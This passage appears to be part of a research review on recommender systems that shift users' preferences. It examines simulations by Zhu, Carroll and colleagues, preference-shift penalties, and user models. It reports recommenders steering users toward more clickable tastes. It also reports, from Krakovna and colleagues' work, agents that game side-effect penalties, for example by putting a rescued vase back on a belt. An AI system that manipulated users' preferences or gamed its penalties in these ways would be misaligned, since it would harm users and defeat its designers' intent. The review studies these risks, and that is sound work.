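The clearest pattern in both simulations was that when more of the training lists came from the strategy aimed at clicks, all the algorithms tended to earn more clicks and to send a smaller share of them to favorites. On a plot of CTR against FCTR, each algorithm moved toward the strategy that had supplied most of its data. This supports the concern that a new ranker can pick up an older ranker's influence by training on its log.

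The details are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues use "mix ratio" in opposite senses. They define a ratio of 1 as meaning that all the data came from the click-maximizing strategy, but in the case study they call data with a ratio of zero "purely greedy". Elsewhere they report that SetRank has the highest FCTR when the ratio is close to 1, and explain that it fits unbiased, unmanipulated data well. This explanation also makes sense only if the scale is reversed. The main table of results is unaffected because it uses a ratio of 0.5, which is an equal mix on either scale.

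If that explanation is right, SetRank learned initial preferences better than the point-wise rankers when its training lists followed those preferences. Considering a whole list would then make an algorithm more sensitive to its data, which could help or hurt. Replacing re-rankers with simpler models could make a system learn less about both decoys and users.

Zhu and colleagues go further and conclude from their experiment that real users can be heavily manipulated. The experiment used data from real searches, but none of the tested algorithms showed a list to a person. The large effect also came from the click-maximizing strategy, and the trained algorithms achieved only 14% to 19% of its gain in clicks.

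### An early live test of a re-ranker

Re-rankers had succeeded with real users before the benchmark appeared. *Seq2Slate* (Bello, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) describes one developed at Google that fills a list one place at a time. After each choice, it scores the remaining items again, so an item's score depends on what is already above it. The researchers wanted the model to learn when items compete for attention and when similar items make one another more appealing.

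Researchers first tested Seq2Slate on two public search datasets with relevance ratings for each document, and used simple rules to simulate clicks. Under one rule, simulated users clicked relevant documents, as well as irrelevant ones that resembled something they had already clicked. On Microsoft's data, Seq2Slate scored 0.44 on mean average precision, a measure of how near the top the clicked documents rank, compared with 0.41 for the best of eight conventional rankers. On Yahoo's data, it scored slightly lower than the best of them, 0.82 against 0.84.

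Bello and colleagues judged these results by the simulated clicks, not the original relevance ratings. A ranker therefore got credit for predicting clicks on irrelevant documents that users chose only because of what they had clicked earlier. The researchers could have used the ratings to measure how much of the improvement on Microsoft's data came from relevant documents, but they did not.

Bello and colleagues then trained the model on roughly ten million examples from a large commercial recommender. On stored data, its mean average precision was 31% higher than that of the ranker already in use. When the model reordered the existing ranker's lists in a live A/B test, the click-through rate rose significantly in the top positions. They took the increase as a sign that the model ranked likely choices higher.

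The click-through rate in the top positions can rise without any increase in total clicks when popular items move up from lower ones. Even an increase in total clicks would be as hard to explain as the one Pei and colleagues found in their live test. Bello and colleagues measured only clicks and had no record of what users would have chosen from items shown alone, so their test could not show why people clicked more.

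## Do recommenders that follow recent clicks change preferences more?

Zhu and colleagues also ran two simulations in which users' preferences could change between rounds of recommendations. In both, recommenders that used a user's latest clicks got more clicks than recommenders that ignored them. A smaller share of those clicks went to users' initial favorites, and preferences changed slightly more. But in the second simulation, these results reversed when most of the training data came from a strategy that followed initial preferences. Preferences in that simulation also changed a great deal under every strategy, including the one that followed initial preferences.

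### Why planning ahead pays in the first simulation

The first simulation has 100 items, ten on each of ten topics. In each round, the program draws ten items at random and the recommender shows the user one of them. Each item has a quality that the recommender can't observe, and some topics have better items on average than others. Users start with a limited amount of time and leave when it runs out, or after 20 rounds. Better items use up less of that time, so users who see them stay longer.

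Suppose Ines has 60 minutes. Each cooking video uses up six minutes and each poker video only three, because the poker videos are better. She clicks 45% of the cooking videos she sees and 30% of the poker videos. If the service shows her only cooking, she leaves after ten videos and an average of 4.5 clicks. If it shows her only poker, she stays for 20 videos and clicks six on average. Cooking is ahead for the first ten videos, but poker gets more clicks in total because she stays longer, even if her tastes never change.

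Zhu and colleagues took this set-up from earlier work at Google, including *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. In that paper's version, quality greatly affects how many items a user can watch. Users begin with 200 units of time, and watching a typical item uses about 0.8 units on the best topic and 7.2 on the worst. A user can therefore watch about 240 items on the best topic but only about 28 on the worst.

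Watching an item in that version also changes the user's interest in its topic, usually by strengthening a taste she already has. If her interest is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, it moves by 0.075, and three times out of four it moves up. A recommender can therefore gain from good topics both because users stay longer and because they may come to click those topics more often. Zhu and colleagues don't give the corresponding numbers for their own version.

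### More clicks over a longer visit

Half of the training data came from a preference-following strategy, which always chose items by the user's initial interests. The other half came from a planner that estimated, for each item, the total clicks from staying with that item's topic in every later round, given the topic's average quality.

Zhu and colleagues trained two algorithms, DNN and GRU, on these data. DNN is a plain neural network that predicts clicks from user and item features. GRU adds a recurrent network that processes, in order, the items the user has clicked so far. The last two columns below assume that CTR covers all 20 rounds and that FCTR is the share of all clicks that went to favorites.

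| Method | CTR | FCTR | PS score | Favorite clicks per user | Other clicks per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-following strategy | 0.3633 | 0.6692 | 0.0024 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| DNN | 0.3725 | 0.5283 | 0.0074 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| GRU | 0.3827 | 0.3195 | 0.0140 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Planner | 0.3860 | 0.2801 | 0.0203 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

The planner earned 6% more clicks than the preference-following strategy but 56% fewer clicks on favorites. GRU earned 3% more clicks than DNN but 38% fewer on favorites. A developer testing GRU and DNN on stored data would hardly have noticed a difference, since their AUCs were 0.6226 and 0.6193.

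Unlike the usual measure, CTR in this experiment depends on how long users stay as well as how often they click what they see, because Zhu and colleagues count users who have run out of time as still present but clicking nothing. The planner had a lower CTR than the preference-following strategy in each of the first nine rounds and a higher one from the tenth round on. As with Ines and the poker videos, the planner's higher total doesn't mean that users found its items more appealing.

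The planner's PS score, which measures how much users' rankings of their favorites changed, is about eight times the preference-following strategy's, but still tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhu and colleagues explain that a user's preferences can change only for the topics she sees, so most of her ranking stays the same.

A rough calculation suggests that at most about 3% of users ended up with a new favorite topic. This assumes that users respond only to an item's topic, that tied items keep the same order, and that the score's parameter p is 0.9. A user whose favorite topic changed would then score at least 0.74, while the planner's average was 0.0203. With p at 0.99, which gives lower ranks much more weight, the limit would be about 16%. Under either value, the planner mostly got users to click items outside their favorites without changing their favorite topic.

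GRU's behavior is harder to explain. Its CTR was 85% of the way from the preference-following strategy's to the planner's, and its FCTR was 90% of the way, compared with 41% and 36% for DNN. Yet GRU was built to predict clicks, and its description mentions no reward for clicks in later rounds. One possibility is that the planner's users stayed longer and so supplied more of the training data. In those longer visits, people kept clicking the same few good topics, and GRU may have learned to continue with whatever a user had just clicked. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

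### Static and dynamic models in a game shop

The second simulation uses real purchase records from *RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which covers 149,414 users of a shop inside a game from the Chinese company NetEase. The shop sells 283 items and shows nine at a time, in three rows of three. A row stays locked until the user has bought everything in the row before it.

Zhu and colleagues simulated users with a neural network trained on these data. It predicts whether a user will take each item, given the user's features, the rest of the page and a list of items the user took earlier. After every round, the program adds the user's new choices to that list, which is the only way the simulated user's preferences can change. Zhu and colleagues call the choices clicks, although the original data record purchases.

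The experiment tested three algorithms, each in a static and a dynamic version. GRU reads the user's history in order, DIN gives more weight to past items that are relevant to the one it is scoring, and BERT4Rec learns by predicting hidden items from those on either side. The static versions read only the history from before the simulation, while the dynamic versions also read the choices the user makes during it.

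The results below are for algorithms trained entirely on data from the click-maximizing strategy. The last two columns again come from multiplying CTR by FCTR.

| Method | CTR | FCTR | PS score | Favorite clicks per 1,000 items | Other clicks per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-following strategy | 0.4375 | 0.9998 | 0.6495 | 437 | 0 |
| GRU, static | 0.4643 | 0.6967 | 0.7575 | 323 | 141 |
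| GRU, dynamic | 0.4855 | 0.6373 | 0.7655 | 309 | 176 |
| DIN, static | 0.4534 | 0.6917 | 0.7566 | 314 | 140 |
| DIN, dynamic | 0.4811 | 0.6738 | 0.7640 | 324 | 157 |
| BERT4Rec, static | 0.4574 | 0.6947 | 0.7558 | 318 | 140 |
| BERT4Rec, dynamic | 0.4947 | 0.6106 | 0.7687 | 302 | 193 |
| Click-maximizing strategy | 0.5515 | 0.5678 | 0.7736 | 313 | 238 |

All three dynamic versions had a higher CTR, a lower FCTR and a higher PS score than their static counterparts. The gain in clicks ranged from 5% for GRU to 8% for BERT4Rec. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error, but chance is a less likely explanation when the differences are in the same direction for three different algorithms.

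The loss to users is less consistent. The dynamic versions of GRU and BERT4Rec received about 14 and 16 fewer favorite clicks per 1,000 items, but the dynamic version of DIN received about 11 more. Its FCTR fell only because clicks on other items rose faster, so these users still got more of what they initially wanted.

The shop's locking rule also makes purchases hard to interpret. A player who wants something in the second row has to buy all three items in the first, including any she doesn't care for. She may therefore buy an item outside her favorites only to unlock a favorite. A simulated user trained on such purchases could reproduce this habit, and a recommender could then get more purchases by mixing favorites with other items.

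Wang and colleagues saw a similar result when they tried reinforcement learning in the real shop. In a month-long A/B test, a system trained with the same method as the click-maximizing strategy raised the value of sales by 23.9% over the existing recommender, although its conversion rate was about 15% lower. They attribute the increase to the system's ability to mix items that interest users with items that don't.

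The shop is also unusual in that picking the best item at each step works poorly there. Wang and colleagues trained a model to generate sequences of items that users might choose, then compared this step-by-step method with searching for the best whole sequence. In the shop data, the step-by-step method scored 0.62 times the average for the top sequences. On four datasets that researchers commonly use, including MovieLens, it scored between 0.99 and 4.50 times that average. Looking ahead therefore helps in this shop, but it may not help on an ordinary video or music service.

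### The pattern reverses with different training data

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the share of training data that came from the click-maximizing strategy between 20% and 100%. The rest came from the preference-following strategy. When the click-maximizing share was small, the static versions, which ignored recent clicks, had the higher CTR, the lower FCTR and the higher PS score, so they were now more manipulative by the benchmark's measures.

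Their explanation is that the preference-following strategy chooses items without regard to what a user has just clicked, so recent clicks are irrelevant to the lists in the training data. A dynamic model may then overfit by learning patterns that are only noise. This could explain why the dynamic models lost clicks. It explains less well why a larger share of their clicks went to favorites, since a model that has learned noise should also be worse at finding favorites.

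Another possible explanation is that recent clicks go to a user's initial favorites more often in one kind of data than in the other. Under the preference-following strategy, 99.98% of clicks go to initial favorites, so a model that learns from those visits to recommend more of what a user just clicked will keep returning to her favorites. Under the click-maximizing strategy, more than 40% of clicks go to other items, so the same rule leads the model away from her favorites. Checking this would require comparing what the dynamic models recommend after clicks on initial favorites and after clicks on other items.

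Following recent clicks does not by itself make a recommender more manipulative. Zhu and colleagues support this when they conclude that models with access to more information are more sensitive to their training data, as the re-ranker SetRank was with single lists. But in their closing summary, they leave out the role of training data and say that algorithms that follow recent behavior lead users to choose less favored items. A company that removed recent clicks from its models on this advice might make matters worse if its training data happened to be mild.

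The shop data allow a more realistic test than a mix of two extreme strategies, though Zhu and colleagues did not run it. Wang and colleagues released separate logs from before and after the shop introduced reinforcement learning, and purchases per page visit rose from 4.89 in the first log to 6.09 in the second. Training the same algorithms on each log would show how much an actual change of recommender affects later recommenders trained on the resulting data.

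The first simulation isn't useful here because Zhu and colleagues report it only for an equal mix of data. GRU's resemblance to the planner might also weaken or reverse with a different mix.

### Most of the shift is common to every strategy

In the game shop, the preference-following strategy, which only ranked items by what users wanted at the start, had a PS score of 0.6495. That is about 84% of the shift measured under the strategy designed to be most manipulative, which scored 0.7736. Switching from static to dynamic models added between 0.007 and 0.013.

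Part of the 0.6495 may come from how the score handles short rankings, and some of it comes from how the simulated user works. Every choice she makes is added to her history, which affects what the network predicts she will want next. Any recommender that gets clicks can therefore shift her preferences, even one that gives her exactly what she asked for.

The click-maximizing strategy was also not rewarded for shifting users' preferences. Its reward was the number of clicks on the current list, given when the list was complete, so it did not depend on what users would want in later rounds. The extra shift looks like a side effect of getting clicks on a wider range of items. Only the planner in the first simulation optimized beyond the current round.

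If preferences change this much under every strategy, the dynamic models' lower FCTR can be explained without assuming that they change preferences more. Suppose Ines starts out liking cooking, and after a few rounds she prefers poker. A static model keeps recommending cooking because it isn't updated with her new clicks. A dynamic model is updated, so it recommends poker. It gets more clicks but a lower FCTR, because FCTR is still calculated with cooking as her favorite, even though poker is a better match for what she wants now.

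The offline results fit this explanation. Including recent clicks raised AUC from about 0.83 to about 0.93 for all three algorithms, so the dynamic models predicted users' next choices much better. The preference-following strategy, which used users' exact initial preferences and never updated them, had the lowest CTR.

Zhu and colleagues could check this by counting the share of clicks that go to users' current favorites, using the later rankings they already compute for the PS score. That would show whether the dynamic models were following users' preferences or getting users to click things they never favored. I suspect that following preferences explains much of the difference, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The check also wouldn't show how much the recommender had changed those preferences in the first place.

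### When the new preference is for something better

The planner in the first simulation earns extra clicks by steering users toward topics with better items. This changes users' preferences and benefits the platform, so it is manipulation under Zhu and colleagues' definition.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* presents the same behavior as a benefit. In its version of the simulation, the best long-horizon recommender produced 5% more engagement than a myopic one that built lists in the simplest way. The average quality of the items users watched rose from −0.54 to −0.31, on a scale where most topics have a negative average. Users' interests affected which item they picked, but only its quality determined how satisfied they were.

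Whether the planner helps people depends on what "quality" means. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, it is whatever makes a user's time run out more slowly. That could be a well-made documentary that leaves Ines wanting another, or a cliffhanger series that keeps her up until two in the morning. The simulation would give both the same CTR, FCTR and PS score.

How the new preference forms also matters. In the Google paper's version, quality doesn't directly affect a user's interests, so she may become fonder of a good topic just because she keeps watching it. *RecSim NG* (2021), which describes a later simulation tool, includes an example in which a user's interests move toward an item she has watched if its quality was positive and away from it if negative. Her tastes then change because she has found out what is good, much as Ines might discover that she enjoys poker. A recommender that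 showed her the best items could speed up this discovery and get a high PS score for it.

A measure of satisfaction would help to tell these cases apart, if it did not simply reward whatever keeps people watching. The ManiScore formula includes a part that Zhu and colleagues call "user satisfaction", but that part is based on FCTR, so it rewards clicks on initial favorites. In the Google paper's version of this world, satisfaction depends only on quality, so a planner could satisfy users more while its FCTR fell.

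## How much of a change is the recommender's doing?

People's tastes change even without a recommender, as they make new friends, grow older or get bored. If Ines's preferences change over two months on a video service, some of that change might have happened anyway. To measure the service's effect, we have to compare her preferences with the ones she would have had without its steering. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, each percentage is her chance of clicking a video on that subject when it appears alone.

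| Subject | At the start | Two months later, with the service | Two months later, without its steering | Total change | The service's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 10% | 40% | 25% | +30 points | +15 points |
| Cooking | 30% | 15% | 15% | −15 points | 0 |
| Opera | 20% | 20% | 45% | 0 | −25 points |

A before-and-after measure such as the PS score uses only the first two columns of percentages. It would therefore include her lost interest in cooking but miss the service's largest effect, which was to keep her from developing a taste for opera.

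No one can observe the third column of percentages, because Ines did use the service. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it from records of what people saw and chose. They argue that before a company releases a new recommender, it should estimate how that recommender would shift preferences, while it can still choose a different one.

### Inferring preferences from choices

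The method represents a user's preferences at step *t* as a vector u_t and each item as a vector x. The value she gets from an item, which stands for engagement, is u_t · x. She chooses one item from each list, and

P(choose x) ∝ s_t(x) · e^(β u_t · x),

where s_t(x) is the share of the list made up of items like x, and β sets how consistently she picks what she values most. If half the items in a list are worth 1 to her and half are worth 0, she picks one worth 1 about 73% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 4.

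Researchers have to supply this rule, including β, and their inferences depend on it. Suppose Ines picks poker over cooking 73% of the time when she sees equal amounts of each. If β is 1, she values poker 1.0 more than cooking, but if β is 4, she values it only 0.25 more. Her choices fit both values of β equally well. Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. They point out that earlier simulations assumed more, because their designers also wrote the rules for how preferences change.

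The estimation then works as follows:

1. A transformer reads a user's past lists and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences.
2. The choice rule turns that distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices, so nobody has to tell it what her preferences were.
3. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program lets it choose a list, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives the forecast.

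A forecast of this kind starts from users as they are now, and an earlier recommender may already have pushed them to an extreme. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices. A third network estimates how the same user's preferences would have developed if she had started with a different recommender. We need that estimate to fill the missing column in Ines's table.

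They tested the networks on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up, and compared them with an ideal estimator that was given the exact rules for how those preferences change. The networks did nearly as well at estimating initial and future preferences, but somewhat worse at estimating how a user would have developed under another recommender. A moderately wrong β made the estimates only slightly worse. It also made the predicted choices less accurate, so a developer with real data might notice the mistake.

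The training data made the task easier than it would be in practice. Of the 10,000 histories, each ten rounds long, 7,500 were used for training. The program picked the lists at random, without regard to the user, and in half of the histories most lists contained every kind of item in equal amounts. Such data resemble a randomized experiment. In a real log, the recommender has shown poker videos to people who already seemed to like poker, which makes it much harder to tell whether the videos created the taste. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different recommenders would provide enough variety to overcome this.

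Companies can use experiments to check the part of such a forecast that covers what users will see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses data from Netflix, predicted how often the system would recommend certain titles when an experiment promoted them, then compared the predictions with what happened. It is harder to check a forecast of what users will come to like, because no log records their preferences.

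### Measuring the distance from a safe change

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change in preferences. They name some changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ].

Here x_t is the item the user chose, u_t represents her preferences at the time, and u_t^safe represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. If Ines chooses poker in all ten rounds, values it at 0.8, and would have valued it at 0.3 under the safe shift, D is 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5. A large D is a reason to investigate a recommender, but it does not prove manipulation.

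They use two versions of u_t^safe. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they describe as a very crude choice. The second is her natural preference shift, which ideally means how her preferences would change if she knew the whole catalog and could choose freely from it. Since no user is in that position, they approximate it with the preferences she would develop if the system showed her random items.

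D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is negative when the user would have valued her choices more under the safe shift than she does now. D also counts only the items she chose, so if the service never shows Ines any opera, the taste for opera she failed to develop adds nothing to D.

A company can subtract D from the engagement that a recommender is trained to maximize. With a penalty weight of ν_1 on the distance from initial preferences and ν_2 on the distance from natural ones, each choice then earns

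(1 − ν_1 − ν_2) x_t · u_t + ν_1 x_t · u_0 + ν_2 x_t · u_t^natural.

Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to setting both penalties to one third. The recommender's reward is highest for items that the user likes now, would have liked at the start, and would like now if she had been seeing random items.

### Engagement with and without the penalty

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An item is worth 1 if it points in the same direction as her preferences, 0 at a right angle, and −1 in the opposite direction. Users started with preferences near 130°.

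The users' preferences changed according to a rule adapted from economics. In each round, users expected their future lists to resemble the most common items in the current one, and their preferences moved toward ones that would make them enjoy those future lists more. For example, a user who expected to see mostly poker would come to like poker.

Users also chose more consistently in some parts of the circle, with β peaking at 1 near 80° and at 4 near 270°. This gives a recommender an incentive to move users toward 270°. When a list contains equal amounts of every kind of item, the choice rule gives an average value per choice of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°.

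When users saw random items, their preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly toward 80°. A long-horizon recommender drove them toward 270° and concentrated them there. A myopic recommender had a weaker effect in the same direction. The table gives totals for each user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
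|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But its users ended up choosing items that would have had no value to them given their initial tastes, and negative value if their tastes had developed naturally.

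The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. Since training maximized that sum, the increase mainly shows that the training worked. Users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to their initial and natural ones, which is more informative.

The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the ordinary myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would be large for a company like Kuaishou, which values gains of a fraction of a percent. The penalized myopic recommender, however, did better than the ordinary one on every measure, including engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe its behavior as somewhat arbitrary, because it optimizes the penalized score only one step at a time.

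Under the penalized long-horizon recommender, users valued their choices less (5.28) than they would have at the start (6.21), so D from initial preferences is −0.93. The system was partly recommending items that suited tastes users no longer had, as one would expect from an objective that weights initial and current preferences equally.

### Replacing the users with a learned model

A real company could not look up anyone's preferences, so it would have to calculate these scores with the trained networks. It might also train the recommender on simulated choices to avoid testing a manipulative system on its customers. Carroll and colleagues tried both steps for the long-horizon recommender. In the table below, "true" scores come from the original simulated users, and "estimated" scores come from the networks that had learned to imitate them.

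| Users in training | Penalty | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Original | yes | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model | no | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model | yes | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the learned model worked well. The resulting penalized recommender had a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 achieved with the original users. The estimates correctly ranked the penalized version above the unpenalized one in both cases, but they reversed the order of the two penalized recommenders, whose true scores are close.

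The larger errors all make the unpenalized recommenders look better than they are. For the one trained on the original users, the estimated sum is 8.91, but the true sum is 6.33. Its estimated score by natural preferences is even further off, at 2.05 instead of −1.09, so the model failed to detect that users were choosing things they would naturally have disliked. The model also underestimated how much the penalty would reduce engagement, at 3% instead of 30%.

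A likely reason is that this recommender shifted users' preferences in ways that the random training lists rarely did, so the networks had few examples of such shifts to learn from. If so, estimates will tend to be least reliable for the recommenders that change people most. A company could use the method to compare two very different systems, but a good score would be weak evidence that a single system is safe.

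The simulation also shows only that the method can work when there is an effect on preferences to find. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that a recommender trained over a long horizon would do better by changing preferences, and they note that real settings may not have this property. Their simulated users had to pick something from every list, whereas a real person can close the app.

### What would have happened otherwise?

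How much of a change we attribute to a recommender depends heavily on the alternative we compare it with. In Zhu and colleagues' game shop, for example, the simulated users can change only by taking items. If the alternative is a shop that offers them nothing, their natural shift is zero and the recommender caused all of the change. Some of the change would count as natural if the alternative shop offered random items instead, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

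Random lists also influence people. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where content from the other side polarizes people, a random mix of political items would make some users more extreme, and this method would count that change as natural. On a real platform with millions of videos, a random list would mostly contain videos that don't interest Ines. She would probably leave, and then other influences would shape her tastes, perhaps including another company's recommender.

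Researchers trying to stop agents from causing side effects have met the same difficulty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several baselines for judging an agent's effect on its surroundings. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one example, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. An agent that loses points for any irreversible change takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. Similarly, a recommender that loses points whenever Ines departs from her initial preferences could score higher by hiding the opera videos she was about to discover.

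An agent penalized for deviating from what would have happened had it done nothing can have a reason to undo its own good work. Another of their agents earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, the intact vase continues to count as a deviation, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a recommender with a natural-shift penalty might help Ines discover opera and then have a reason to put her off it, because she would not have liked opera without the recommender.

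Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase, and the rescued vase becomes part of the new baseline. To catch delayed effects, such as placing a vase on a belt that will break it later, the comparison has to include the future results of both acting and doing nothing. This method removed both problems in small grid worlds, where "doing nothing" has an obvious meaning. A recommender has to show something whenever a user opens the app, so its designers would still have to decide what counts as doing nothing.

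### Judging by preferences the user no longer has

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) return to these baselines in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and find faults in both. They define influence as any difference between how a person's preferences develop with a system and how they would develop if the system did nothing. They then ask which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve.

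Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who in his natural state values each conspiracy video at −100. After he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further video at +100. A system that maximizes the total value of the videos to him when he sees them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that judges videos by his initial preferences will leave him alone if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him that way and draw him back in if he loses interest. They call this lock-in.

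Serving a user's initial preferences does not guarantee that they stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there because that is what he originally wanted. A system that follows his natural preferences does the same, since he would have kept the ambition if nobody had encouraged him to act on it.

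Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible objectives. Five of them bear directly on recommenders.

| What the system maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Value by the user's preferences at each moment | It can gain by making her easier to please |
| Value by her initial preferences | It can stop her from changing her mind |
| Value by her natural preferences | It has no reason to help her develop beyond them, and may still influence her |
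| Value at each moment, on condition that her preferences develop naturally | It may have to do almost nothing |
| Only results that every version of her would prefer to inaction | Often, nothing but inaction qualifies |

The last objective allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. The service may introduce Ines to opera if she would be glad of the introduction whether or not she had a taste for it. But the objective permits nothing in Bob's case, because his two selves disagree about every conspiracy video. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Better estimates would not solve the problem, because their analysis already assumes that the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change.

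This weakens the case for treating natural shifts as safe, but a natural shift can still be a baseline for measuring how much change the service caused. If Ines's taste for poker would have risen by 15 points under the chosen alternative and rose by 30 with the service, the service added 15 points relative to that alternative. Whether those points were good for her is a separate question. The penalized objective combines the questions of what the service caused and whether it was good, so it also discourages harmless changes that nobody thought to include among the safe ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledged this drawback in 2022.

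### Users who resist

So far, users have been passive, although people may notice that a feed is changing them and use it less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who tries to stay near the opinion she started with. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Let x_0 be her innate opinion, n the average opinion of the people who influence her, and r the position of the item the system recommends. Her next opinion is

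a x_0 + b n + (1 − a − b) r, if she clicks, and

(a x_0 + b n) / (a + b), if she does not.

The weights a and b set how strongly her innate opinion and other people influence her. Whenever her opinion has drifted from x_0 by more than a tolerance, she divides her chance of clicking by a fixed number. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if clicking every time would move her opinion beyond the tolerance, her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero.

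One of their simulations uses a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. Suppose a user with an innate opinion of −1 keeps seeing items at 1 and clicks 90% of the time. If no one else influences her, n is just her own current opinion, and the formulas give her a long-run average opinion of 0.01, about halfway to the recommended position. If she reacts to the drift, she returns to −1.

A recommender can change a user's opinion through other people, even if she ignores its recommendations. Suppose she is one of 100 users who all start with an opinion of −1. The other 99 click on everything and settle at about 0.11. She stops clicking but still listens to them, and ends up at about −0.78. Since everyone started with the same opinion, nobody would have moved without the recommender, so it caused her whole drift of 0.22.

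In an A/B test on a social platform, people in the comparison group can have friends who use the recommender being tested. If it influences them through those friends, a researcher who treats their preference changes as natural would get the wrong answer, because the measured difference between the groups would understate the recommender's effect on both.

A user who resists also gives up some of the benefit of clicking. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that she weighs this benefit against the drift in her opinion. In the example without other people, if every click is worth 1, she is better off clicking 90% of the time whenever she gives the benefit more than about 53% of the weight. So a user may notice the drift and still go along with it because she enjoys the content.

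The model has the same bias as a baseline of initial preferences, because it counts every departure from the innate opinion as a loss. In the model, a user who discovered a taste for opera would respond by watching less of it. The model also rules out lasting change, because it assumes that opinions return to their innate state when people stop clicking. But it gives another reason not to treat a high click-through rate as a sign of influence, since the users who feel the influence most may be the ones who stop clicking.

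### A changed feed without a changed taste

Randomly assigning people to groups avoids the need to model their minds, but the comparison can still mislead if the recommender keeps learning. Suppose a service promotes opera to half its users for a month and then stops. Two months later, those users may still click more opera videos than the others do, even if their tastes haven't changed, because the recommender learned from their clicks during the promotion and still shows them more opera.

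*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) offers another explanation. If a system underestimates someone's interest in a subject, it rarely shows her anything on it, so she has few chances to correct the mistake by clicking. A temporary promotion of the subject gives her those chances. After the promotion ends, the system still shows her more of the subject than it used to, because her clicks revealed an interest she already had.

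For example, the service might have shown Ines 5 opera videos in every 100 before the promotion and 20 in every 100 after it. If she clicks 40% of the opera videos she sees both before and after, her opera clicks rise from 2 to 8 per 100 videos shown, while her taste stays the same. To find out whether the promotion changed people's tastes, the service could show both groups identical lists for a while after it ended. If the group that saw the promotion then clicked a larger share of the opera videos than the other group did, their tastes would have changed.

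## Can simulated users stand in for people?

A researcher who wants to find out whether a promotion changed people's tastes needs a company willing to run the experiment, and companies have reasons to refuse. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025) notes that live tests can take weeks, need millions of users to detect a small effect, and may give some of those users a worse service. A live test of manipulation would also require the company to try to manipulate its customers.

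Zhu and colleagues' scores require each user's probability of clicking every item when it is shown alone, both before and after using the recommender. Even a willing company could not observe these probabilities, but researchers can calculate them for simulated users. Researchers can also reset a simulated user to her starting state and test a different recommender, which is impossible with a real person. The results are informative about people only if simulated users' preferences change the way people's do.

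### What each kind of simulated user assumes

| Kind | Source of the clicks | How preferences change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | A formula that the researchers chose | As the formula dictates | The political media simulation of Kasirzadeh and Evans |
| Model learned from logs | A network trained to predict recorded choices | Through the history the network receives, following patterns in the log | The game shop of Zhu and colleagues |
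| Language-model agent | A language model with a description of a person and a record of what she has seen | Through that record, and through whatever the model's training text contained about how people behave | *SimUSER* |

Anyone can read and change a hand-written rule for simulated users, but the choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose a left-wing user sees a month of right-wing videos. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, she becomes more attached to left-wing videos. Under the rule that Jiang and colleagues used, she loses interest in right-wing videos if she keeps skipping them. Under Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's rule, she drifts to the right if she clicks, then returns to her old opinion once she stops.

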